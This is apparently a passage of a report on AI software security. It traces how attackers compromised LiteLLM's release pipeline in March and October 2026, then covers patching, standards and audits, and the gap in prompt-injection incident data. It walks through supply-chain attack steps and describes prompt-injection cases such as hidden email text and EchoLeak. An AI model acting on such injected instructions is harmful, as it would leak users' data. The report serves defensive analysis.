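The March attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security. Aqua disclosed a breach on 1 March and replaced its keys over several days. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's later explanation that the attacker could have used a still-valid key to steal the new ones. On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP compromised Trivy.

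LiteLLM ran Trivy whenever it built a release. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build script always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking it against a recorded hash. This exposed the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware disrupted his computer.

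LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI received the uploads and imposed the quarantine.

Automated systems install the same package repeatedly, so the number of downloads isn't the number of victims. In August the security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack. It linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company's domain can appear in such an archive even if the company itself wasn't breached. Some of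 the data may also come from other stages of the campaign, since the security firm SOCRadar, quoted by CPO Magazine, called the 40 minutes "the closing act".

LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* release notes describe a thorough response, with a one-week pause, a forensic review by two outside firms and a from-scratch rebuild of the release pipeline, the chain of programs that turns source code into a published package. The new pipeline used short-lived credentials and signed its container images, the ready-to-run copies of the software, so that users could, in LiteLLM's words, "independently verify they came from us". Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish.

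On 27 May, however, someone at the company put a configuration file in a public code repository, exposing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM platform. The team noticed the mistake and flagged the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to that key.

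On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. There he found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account, which gave him control of all its code. He then stole similar tokens from two engineers. If LiteLLM had replaced every key after 90 days, this one would have stopped working in August. In a 2026 SANS survey cited by Orca Security, 92% of organisations failed to replace machine credentials within 90 days.

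IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that in that October LiteLLM had also temporarily relaxed its rule about the office laptop so that two engineers could ship bug fixes every day. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to change the pipeline and another to approve the release. The changed pipeline took its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine repository, "BerriAI/litellm". It then, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

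| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A compromised scanner in the build | A master key that nobody had cancelled |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |

The October malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. About four and a half hours after the first thefts, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. Customers who got LiteLLM through its private enterprise registry were not affected.

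The signature was genuine, so a user who checked it would have installed the malware with more confidence. But the records attached to the container image gave the wrong repository name, and a program that compared it with the expected name could have rejected the image. LiteLLM has since switched to signing without a stored key, so there is no signing key to steal. This change would probably not have helped in October, because the attacker used the real pipeline to sign the image.

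### Protecting the assistant from a bad release

The email assistant's filters would not have detected either attack, because the malware arrived as a software update. The company could have avoided both by controlling when it accepts new code. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package, so a restarted server installs the same code as before. PyPI estimates that in March, 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version and took the latest one.

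A cooldown delays planned updates. With a three-day cooldown, the installer ignores any version less than three days old. In both attacks, PyPI quarantined the malicious versions within three hours, before a three-day cooldown would have ended. Container images need similar care, because in October the label "latest" pointed to a malicious image for over two and a half hours.

Cooldowns protect the companies that use them partly because other users install new releases sooner and discover the malware, so they would work less well if everybody waited. Discovery doesn't depend entirely on victims, because PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan packages. But in March PyPI also received 13 reports from concerned users, and McMahon found the malware by running it.

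Delays also do nothing about malware that stays hidden for longer than they last, and a new version released as a fix may be no safer. In an earlier attack on the image-recognition package Ultralytics, the maker removed two versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency and published a repaired one. Users then reported that two later versions were also malicious, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*.

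### What a hosted model leaves to the customer

When an organisation rents a service, the provider takes over some of this work: it protects the model file, maintains the servers and installs patches. In 2026, researchers found that they could bypass the login of LiteLLM's gateway by altering the line of a web request that names the host. LiteLLM updated its cloud customers' systems before it published the flaw, but customers who ran their own gateway had to install the update themselves.

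The owner of the email assistant still has to:

- protect and replace the keys with which the assistant calls the model
- decide which mail and records it sends to the provider
- configure the provider's optional safeguards
- restrict the assistant's tools and permissions
- test the assistant again when the provider changes the model
- keep its own packages and connectors up to date

Many customers appear to neglect the first of these duties, according to Orca Security's data. Among organisations using OpenAI's software, 28.4% kept at least one key in an insecure place, up from 20% in 2024. Among users of Anthropic's software kit, the share rose from 13% to 40%. Orca also found that 57.1% of organisations using Amazon's Bedrock, a service that hosts models, had not configured its guardrails. Some of them may use another supplier's filter, so the share with no filter may be lower.

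### From a report to a repair

LiteLLM also had an ordinary programming error in 2026, CVE-2026-42208, and its repair followed the usual steps.

1. **Report.** A researcher told LiteLLM through its bug bounty programme about a SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys.
2. **Confirmation.** LiteLLM reviewed the report and worked out that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 were vulnerable. The CVE number lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
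3. **Severity.** Most flaws get a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9.0 or more is critical.
4. **Fix.** LiteLLM repaired the code in version 1.83.7.
5. **Disclosure.** It published a security advisory after the fix was available, so that customers could act on the news.
6. **Update.** Each customer had to find its copies of LiteLLM and install the new version.
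7. **Retest.** The customer confirms that every copy runs the new version and tries the attack again.

A severity score describes how bad a flaw can be, but the customer has to work out whether the flaw affects its own system. Another LiteLLM flaw from 2026, CVE-2026-35030, was rated critical because it let attackers bypass the login. But it affected only systems that had turned on a certain login method, which is off by default in LiteLLM. The owner of the email assistant should repair a medium-severity flaw that any stranger can reach by email before a critical one in a feature the assistant doesn't use.

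Organisations need to install security updates before attackers exploit the flaws they fix. According to Sophos, attackers exploited CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM, within 36 hours and targeted databases that contained keys to AI providers. In June 2026 the US agency CISA cut the time its binding directive allows for repairing the highest-risk flaws to three days, which is still twice as long as LiteLLM's customers had. CISA cited AI as a reason attackers now move faster.

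A three-day cooldown would also have been too long. A company therefore needs to install security fixes faster than routine updates. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. LiteLLM argues that AI agents make this much easier, and in October it announced that it would first distribute fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry. Organisations with access get time to update before the details are public. Everyone else stays vulnerable for longer without knowing it, and an attacker who already knows the flaw has more time to exploit it.

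Retesting an ordinary software flaw is simpler than retesting a prompt injection, because the same input normally produces the same result, so testers don't need 29 failures in a row to rule out luck. They still need to try variations, since a first repair can be incomplete. LiteLLM repaired the host-name bypass in version 1.84.0, then strengthened the related code in several later versions.

### Flaws that no patch closes

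Upgrading to LiteLLM 1.83.7 or later fixes CVE-2026-42208, but no model version is guaranteed to resist hidden instructions in email. A company can only make that weakness rarer or less harmful.

If the company's tracking system offers only "open" and "fixed", someone will eventually mark the stranger's white-text email as fixed because that one email no longer works. A more useful entry would give the attack's success rate in the last test, the model version and date, and the limits on what a successful attack could reach. It would stay open as long as the assistant reads strangers' mail.

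Some flaws lie between the two types. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security published an advisory on Anthropic's software kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. One part of the kit runs any command another program gives it. LiteLLM used this part, and anyone with a valid LiteLLM key could have supplied a command. Its developers fixed their own product by restricting the function to administrators. Because the danger came from how the two pieces of software were combined, every product built on the kit had to be checked separately.

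Bounty rules influence which of these flaws researchers look for. LiteLLM says it pays for reports of supply-chain attacks and of access to its gateway without a login. The MCP flaw required a valid key, so it would not have qualified as either. Microsoft's Copilot programme typically pays nothing for invented content or for injections that affect only the attacker. Both companies reasonably pay for the flaws they expect to do the most damage. But a researcher who finds a new way to trick a model, and cannot yet use it to steal anything, has little financial reason to report it.

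### What Orca's data can support

Orca Security, a cloud security company, measured unrepaired AI software in the second quarter of 2026 using data from the live systems of over 1,200 organisations that use its platform. One advantage over a survey is that the platform examines the software itself rather than relying on what managers believe. However, Orca's customers aren't a random sample, because they have bought a security product and run much of their software in the cloud.

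Orca found that 81.2% of organisations with AI packages had at least one known vulnerability in those packages, up from 62% in 2024. Much of the software it counts as AI packages has wider uses. The most common flaw, present at 72.8% of organisations using AI, was in Pillow, a library for handling images.

The increase could have happened without companies becoming worse at patching, because the chance of having at least one known flaw grows with the number of packages. If each package independently has a 5% chance of containing a known flaw, an organisation with 19 packages has a 62% chance of having at least one flaw, and one with 33 has an 82% chance. Installing more AI software between the two reports would therefore produce almost the same rise, even if organisations maintained each package as well as before.

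An attacker also can't always use a known vulnerability. Suppose Pillow has an error in the code that opens a rare image format. If the email assistant opens every picture that strangers attach, an attacker can reach the error by sending an image in that format, but if the assistant reads only text, the faulty code never runs. The 81.2% therefore can't be read as the share of organisations that someone could break into through an AI package.

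The 99.9% figure is much weaker. Of 104,390 alerts with an available fix, 104,284 were open, so only 106 were closed. Orca concludes that defenders apply roughly one in a thousand available fixes. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026), an Orca article republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, presents the figure as evidence of slow patching, and Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* repeats it in the headline.

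The conclusion holds only if alerts stay in the count after a company has installed the fix, and Orca doesn't mention this when describing its method. A company that received 1,000 alerts last year and fixed 900 of them would have 10% unpatched if the platform keeps closed alerts, but 100% if it deletes them, because only the 100 open alerts would remain.

The second explanation seems more likely for most of Orca's data. Companies routinely rebuild servers with newer software, which would close many alerts even if nobody cared about security. It's hard to believe that over 1,200 organisations closed only 106 alerts between them.

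Orca also reports that the share of alerts with a public exploit, meaning published code or instructions for using the flaw, rose from 0.2% to 50.1% in two years. Its report describes half of all AI vulnerabilities as "actively exploitable", but the figure counts alerts, and one widespread flaw can cause many of them. An exploit published for a single flaw in Pillow could move thousands of alerts into this category. The 250-fold increase might also reflect a change in the packages Orca tracks or in the sources it searches for exploits. An increase is still consistent with what happened to LiteLLM's customers, and Woo is right to advise considering available exploits as well as severity when deciding what to patch first.

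The report lists the March attack on LiteLLM as typosquatting, in which attackers publish a fake package under a similar name, but PyPI and Datadog Security Labs both state that the attackers compromised the real package. Checking the spelling of a package's name, which helps buyers avoid fakes, would therefore not have protected them in March.

Orca's best evidence of slow patching is that 46.9% of organisations using AI still had a flaw in numpy, a library for numerical calculations, five years after it became public in 2021. That figure doesn't depend on how Orca counts closed alerts. The flaw has a medium severity score of 5.3, so some of those organisations may have decided it could wait, while others probably don't know it is there.

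## Standards, audits and legal duties

Outsiders can rarely see whether a company installs its updates or limits what its AI assistant can access. A business customer may therefore ask for a certificate, or send a questionnaire that names half a dozen standards. These standards differ widely in what they require and in what compliance proves.

### Five kinds of document

| Kind | Example | What it requires of the email assistant's owner |
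|---|---|---|
| List of risks | OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications | Nothing, but the company can use it to look for risks it has missed |
| Management standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | A policy, named roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers |
| Technical baseline | ETSI EN 304 223 | Security measures such as an inventory, limited permissions, tests and logs |
| Certificate | A certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 | Passing an outside audit, and further audits to keep the certificate |
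| Law | Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Resistance to attack, but only if the assistant counts as high-risk |

Standards and audits are voluntary unless a customer makes them a condition of a contract, but legal duties apply whether or not a company agrees to them. OWASP publishes a "crosswalk" that links its guidance to other frameworks, so that a company doesn't have to collect the same evidence several times.

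### NIST's draft profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing voluntary guidance on AI and cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) builds on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which divides security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile adds AI-specific considerations and suggested priorities to each function. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in defence, and attacks by people who use AI. The email assistant's owner would mainly need the material on securing AI systems.

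The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *Draft NIST Guidelines Rethink Cybersecurity for the AI Era*. In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies must use instead of "artificial intelligence" under a recent executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

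Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, regulators and plaintiffs may use the profile as a benchmark for reasonable security. If the email assistant leaked a customer's record, her lawyer could ask why the company had ignored the profile. That argument will be stronger once NIST finalises it.

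### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. To follow it, the email assistant's owner would decide which AI systems to include, assess their risks and their effects on people, and choose controls from the standard's annex or elsewhere. It would have to justify leaving out any control in the annex. It would then audit itself, report to senior managers and correct any problems it found. The standard also covers matters other than security, such as fairness and transparency.

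Certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates, after their auditors read documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It covers the management system within a stated scope, so a company could hold one for its customer service AI that doesn't cover its developers' coding tool.

Because auditors work from samples, they can miss failures even within the scope. Suppose the company has granted its AI systems 60 permissions, three of which are broader than its policy allows. If an auditor checks ten at random, the probability of missing all three is

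(50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 57%

One of those three could be the key that opens the whole customer database.

### ETSI's baseline

The European standards body ETSI sets out more specific measures in its baseline. The baseline builds on the UK government's voluntary code of practice for AI security and on earlier guidelines from British and American agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI first published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards, but companies do not have to follow it.

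ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles that run from design to disposal. It assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a system operator runs one within its own infrastructure. The email assistant's owner is both, because it built the assistant around a rented model and now runs it. To comply, it has to:

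- keep an inventory of its assets and the connections between them
- give the assistant only the permissions its function requires, and assess their risk
- test the assistant before deployment, and re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use
- log what the system and its users do
- publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities
- write, test and maintain an incident plan
- tell users about security threats that the developers cannot resolve

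The last duty applies well to prompt injection. The company would have to warn its staff that hidden text in an email can mislead the assistant, and should ideally explain what to watch for.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Some important measures are only recommendations, including using independent security testers and analysing logs. A company could therefore comply fully while having its own developers do the testing and checking its logs only after a customer complains.

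The baseline also lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk. Two companies with identical assistants could both comply even if one has an employee check every reply and the other sends replies automatically.

### Article 15 and whom it binds

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, protective measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but the general duty seems broad enough to include it.

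These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to two later dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out:

- **2 December 2027** (previously 2 August 2026) for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services
- **2 August 2028** (previously 2 August 2027) for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery

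The EU AI Act puts the main burden on the provider of a high-risk system, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Deployers, the organisations that use such a system, have lighter duties, including following the provider's instructions, arranging human oversight and keeping logs. The Act also covers importers and distributors, and it can apply to companies outside the EU, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes.

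An assistant that answers questions about late orders is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. If the company also used it to rank emailed job applications, it would probably fall under the Act's high-risk category for employment. The company would then be the system's provider, even though it rents the model, because it built the system and put it into service. Data protection law is more urgent for an assistant that only answers questions about orders. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires companies to secure the personal data they handle in proportion to the risk, whether or not AI is involved.

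A recital in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, the provider is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. ETSI doesn't claim that status for its baseline. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) invited comments until 15 July on prEN 18282, the draft standard written for Article 15's security duties. A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, had reached its formal vote in June but was not yet harmonised, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

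### Documented processes and measured results

| Requirement | Source | What the company has to show | Would a bad result mean failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks and carry out internal audits | ISO/IEC 42001 | Records of the process | Not if the company records it and responds |
| Keep an inventory | ETSI | A list of assets | Yes, if an auditor finds a missing system |
| Limit permissions | ETSI | The permissions and a risk assessment | Yes, if the assistant has access it doesn't need |
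| Test before deployment | ETSI | That a test took place | Unclear, because there is no pass mark |
| Withstand attacks | ETSI and Article 15 | That the system resists them | Yes in principle, but neither sets a threshold |
| Declare accuracy | Article 15 | Measured figures | Only if they fall below "an appropriate level" |

Article 15 of the Act calls for a published measurement of accuracy but sets no security metric. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested, which should help buyers compare systems. But a provider could choose an easy test, and the choice of test can change the result a great deal, as it did for GPT-6 Astra.

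A checklist can weaken a requirement further. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article into yes-or-no checks. One is whether the company has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. Read literally, this check allows a "yes" even if half of the tests fail.

A better check is hard to write because nobody has agreed what level of resistance is appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a gap between the law's terms and machine learning research, and offers its analysis to people who write standards and benchmarks. prEN 18282 is meant to provide "objective criteria", according to its summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. A fixed limit on the attack success rate would be objective, but developers could train their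 models against the official attacks and pass without resisting new ones. The limit on permissions avoids this problem because an auditor can look up what the assistant's key gives it access to, and the answer doesn't depend on which attacks somebody tried.

### "The system is certified, so it is secure"

Suppose the company that owns the email assistant earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate means auditors concluded that the company manages its AI in the way the standard describes. They may never have sent the assistant a malicious email, and the company may have recorded prompt injection as a risk it accepts. A customer who sees the certificate on the company's website would be wrong to read it as a promise that strangers can't get her record.

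A certificate against a technical baseline would support a stronger claim, since the auditors would have examined more of the assistant's safeguards. It still wouldn't justify calling the assistant "secure", because ETSI cautions that AI systems retain a higher level of risk even with controls in place. According to techUK, ETSI's guidance on assessing compliance with the baseline was still in development in January 2026.

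Certificates also go out of date. If the company changes the assistant's model, instructions or tools twice a month, the system will have changed 24 times by a year after the audit. ETSI (2026) says that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing, and has published a method for automated, continuous assessment. This would help people notice a broken safeguard sooner, but it can check only what somebody has defined as compliance. It could confirm every day that the mail filter is running while a new kind of attack gets past it.

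ETSI's baseline contains no figures on whether organisations that comply suffer fewer incidents, and there can be none for Article 15 yet because its duties don't begin until December 2027. For ISO/IEC 42001, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies could easily mislead. If each group suffered 20 breaches, but the certified companies detected 15 of theirs and the others, with poorer logs, detected five, the certified companies would appear to have three times as many breaches. The comparison could also make certification look more effective than it is, since companies that can afford it can probably afford better security staff. A useful study would have to compare similar companies and look for breaches in the same way in both groups.

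### Rules that software enforces

Audits of an agent's safeguards are periodic, but software can check every action the agent takes. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is a specification for such checks. It defines hooks, points where an agent's platform pauses and passes control to other software, and describes how that software can enforce safety policies. With ACS, a company could write its policies once and use them on several platforms.

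NHIMG's *Agent Control Standard v0.1.0 exposes the runtime governance gap* describes the standard's three layers. One places hooks at events such as tool calls and changes to memory. Another sends a record of each event to the company's existing monitoring tools, and the third keeps an up-to-date list of the agent's models, tools and data sources. In the email assistant, a hook before the sending tool could refuse any reply that contains another customer's record. The standard provides the hook, but the company has to write the rule and work out whose data a reply contains.

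The standard is also very new. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) gives the release date of version 0.1.0 as 27 May 2026. Fogel works for the vendor Pillar, one of the standard's founding contributors. Buyers should check which "ACS" a product supports, because Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same abbreviation and much the same purpose.

### What the paperwork is for

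Defenders of standards can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that technical safeguards decay without the owners, records and budgets that standards create. Somebody has to renew the assistant's short-lived credentials, rerun old attacks after a model update and remove unused access. This work is dull and easy to postpone, but an audit gives it a deadline. A security manager who can't get money to prevent a hypothetical theft may well get it if a large customer will leave unless the organisation is certified.

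LiteLLM's second breach supports this view. With a named owner and a monthly review of open security tasks, somebody would probably have cancelled the exposed master key in time, without any new technology. Zeltser and Yu's finding that undecided accountability is linked to missing controls also supports it.

The reply is less convincing when a company treats the audit as the goal. The same few people often write the documents and maintain the safeguards, so nobody may review the assistant's permissions during a month spent preparing for auditors. EU lawmakers softened another of the Act's duties, on staff knowledge of AI, partly because of the burden on smaller firms.

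ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the email assistant's owner can use this to get more out of an audit. Its criteria could bar the assistant from sending replies automatically if any test email has extracted another customer's record since the last change. The auditors would then have a measured result to check as well as a process.

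## What incidents show about whether the safeguards work

A lack of known incidents doesn't show that a safeguard works, even though incidents seem to test safeguards more directly than audits do. If a company has a mail filter and no known thefts, the filter may have stopped every attack, nobody may have attacked, or nobody may have noticed a theft.

### A fair comparison

As with certificates, researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without a safeguard to show that it works. Suppose a supplier runs the email assistant for 400 companies. It develops a check that stops replies containing another customer's record, but has only enough staff to install it at half the companies this year. If it picks those 200 at random, the two groups should differ only by chance in size, budget and appeal to attackers. At the end of the year, an investigator who doesn't know which companies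 had the check searches all the logs for records that reached the wrong person.

The main difficulty is that successful attacks are probably rare. If 2% of companies without the check lose a record in a year, compared with 1% of companies with it, the supplier would expect four cases in the first group and two in the second. Chance could easily produce that difference. The study would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 1%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive.

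The supplier could get more data by sending all 400 companies the same harmless test emails. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it tested a browser agent with and without extra safeguards. Such tests are good evidence of a safeguard's effect because nothing else changes, but they use testers in place of real attackers. Incident records cover real attacks, but they are weaker evidence of a safeguard's effect because companies chose their own safeguards and nobody searched every company equally hard for incidents.

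### What OWASP counted

For its 2026 list of risks, OWASP checked the practitioners' vote against incident records for the first time. According to ReversingLabs (2026), a software security vendor, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort into categories, while the other 1,075, about 14%, had too little.

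The vote made up three-quarters of each final score and the incident data one-quarter. The project's leaders wanted the data to move a risk up or down when it clearly differed from the vote, but didn't want one noisy year to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

The weighting mattered most for prompt injection. It came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. Invicti reports that misinformation had the widest gap between the two rankings, near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident records.

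The 7,714 records combine entries about vulnerabilities and harms, so the total isn't a count of attacks. A vulnerability database has one entry for each flaw, even if criminals used it against a thousand companies, or if a vendor repaired it after a researcher's report and no criminal ever used it. The harm database presumably lists events, including some without an attacker, such as a chatbot giving a customer false advice. The total can show that a type of failure exists and roughly what people record about it, but not how often attackers succeed, let alone how often safeguards stop them.

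### Why prompt injection has so few records

OWASP attributes the low count to what it calls a "defense effect". In the passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, it argues that teams fight injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This explanation needs five premises:

1. Attackers often try prompt injection.
2. Many organisations defend against it.
3. Their defences stop most attempts.
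4. Attempts that fail leave no public record.
5. Organisations defend less well against the risks that have more records.

The fourth premise is almost certainly true, because people don't request CVE numbers for emails that a filter blocked. The third has some support from tests, in which the best models of 2026 resisted most known attacks. The first has much less support. The study that found hidden text in about one résumé in a hundred suggests that attempts are common in one setting, but it covers job applicants rather than people trying to steal data.

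The second premise looks doubtful outside the best-run companies. Only 11% of security professionals in O'Reilly's survey were concerned about prompt injection, and a quarter of organisations in NeuralTrust's had no AI-specific controls. OWASP refers to "mature teams", but the public databases also cover all other teams. The fifth premise is necessary because the argument is about a ranking, and strong defences against every risk would lower all the counts together. The published accounts of OWASP's method contain no evidence for this premise.

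OWASP's Steve Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, detection should be stopping a shrinking share of attacks. The explanation could still hold if companies prevent damage in other ways, such as by limiting permissions, but then those measures would be responsible rather than detection.

There are at least four rival explanations: attacks succeed unnoticed, victims don't report them, attacks are still rare, or the records are in another category. The number of records can be written as

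*R* = *A* × (1 − *s*) × *n* × *r* × *c*

where *A* is the number of attempts, *s* the share that defences stop, *n* the share of successes that somebody notices, *r* the share of those that reach a public database, and *c* the share of those that the database files under prompt injection. In the table, invented figures for each explanation produce the same 100 records.

| Explanation | Attempts | Stopped | Successful attacks | Noticed | Reported | Filed as injection | Records |
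|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good defences | 100,000 | 99% | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 100% | 100 |
| Few attacks | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 100% | 100 |
| Unnoticed | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 1% | 20% | 100% | 100 |
| Unreported | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 50% | 0.4% | 100% | 100 |
| Filed elsewhere | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 100 |

The number of successful attacks ranges from 1,000 to 50,000, so the count of records alone reveals very little about the defences.

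**Unnoticed attacks.** Organisations are slow to notice breaches of any kind. Breached organisations in IBM's 2026 study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that organisations' own security teams and tools detected only half of breaches, while outsiders or the attackers revealed the rest. These figures exclude breaches that nobody found. Prompt injection is probably harder to notice than most attacks, because it looks like routine use in the logs.

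**Unreported attacks.** IBM's interviews are confidential, so they can include incidents that companies never made public. In the 2025 study, 13% of 600 organisations reported a breach through an AI model or application, and 17% of those, or about 13 organisations, said prompt injection was involved. Nobody outside the study can check how many of the 13 appear in a public database. Companies that have to tell their customers about a leak don't usually have to publish the prompt injection that caused it.

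The same interviews give some evidence that prompt injection is still uncommon. It came fourth among the five types of AI incident, behind supply-chain compromise, model inversion and evasion. Attackers may not need it yet, since SecureWorld reports that phishing was the most common way into an organisation for the fourth year running. A criminal who can get an employee's password with a fake login page has little reason to learn how to mislead the employee's AI assistant. That could change as assistants gain access to more data.

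The records may also be filed under other categories. Microsoft described EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that let an email extract internal data, as "AI command injection", according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. But *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, cites Microsoft's entry under the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". A classifier that relied on the title would file it under OWASP's second category instead of the first. The attack on the coding assistant Cline began with prompt injection and ended with a malicious software release, so it could easily be filed as a supply-chain incident.

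IBM's respondents may also have confused the names of attacks. Surprisingly, more of them reported model inversion, a difficult technique for recovering training data, than prompt injection. Some may have used "model inversion" for any case in which an AI system leaked information.

All of these explanations are probably partly true, and researchers could find out which matter most. If good defences explain the low count, filter logs should contain many genuine attacks, and similar companies without filters should have more incidents. If attacks are rare, companies with and without filters should both find few attacks. A thorough search of old logs would reveal attacks that nobody noticed, as OpenAI's review of old test runs uncovered the Medicare breach. OWASP's team could find misfiled cases by rereading a sample of its disclosure records and looking for the original cause.

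Without such checks, the explanation fits any result, because people could read a high count as evidence that prompt injection is dangerous and a low one as evidence that teams are fighting it. Invicti goes further and concludes that low counts "mean the defenses are working", which the records can't support. OWASP may still be right to rank prompt injection first, since a company can reasonably worry most about an attack that could let a stranger do anything its assistant can do, even if the attack has rarely happened. The incident count adds little to that judgement about possible damage.

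### IBM's breached organisations

IBM's 2026 data come closer to a comparison of organisations with and without a safeguard. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out 3,558 interviews about breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sponsored and analysed the study, sells the kinds of identity and encryption products that the findings favour, as Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out.

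Of these organisations, 21% had a security incident involving an AI model or application. Among those, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, which include permissions based on a person's role and a second proof of identity at login. Across all 602, 40% applied access controls to AI models and data. If the 40% and the 92% refer to the same kind of control, the breach rates follow:

- About 126 organisations had an AI incident (21% of 602).
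- About 116 of them lacked controls (92% of 126), and 10 had them.
- In the whole sample, about 241 organisations had controls (40% of 602), and 361 did not.
- The rate without controls was 116 out of 361, or 32%.
- The rate with controls was 10 out of 241, or 4%.

The estimate that access controls cut the risk of an AI incident by about 87% has several problems.

First, the two figures probably measure different things. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that 40% of organisations used access controls on AI "at all", whereas the 92% figure refers to a lack of *proper* controls. A company that protects its AI tools with one shared password has some access control, but few people would call it proper. The share of all 602 organisations with proper controls must therefore be below 40%, and the result depends heavily on how far below.

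| Organisations with proper controls | AI incident rate with them | AI incident rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 32% |
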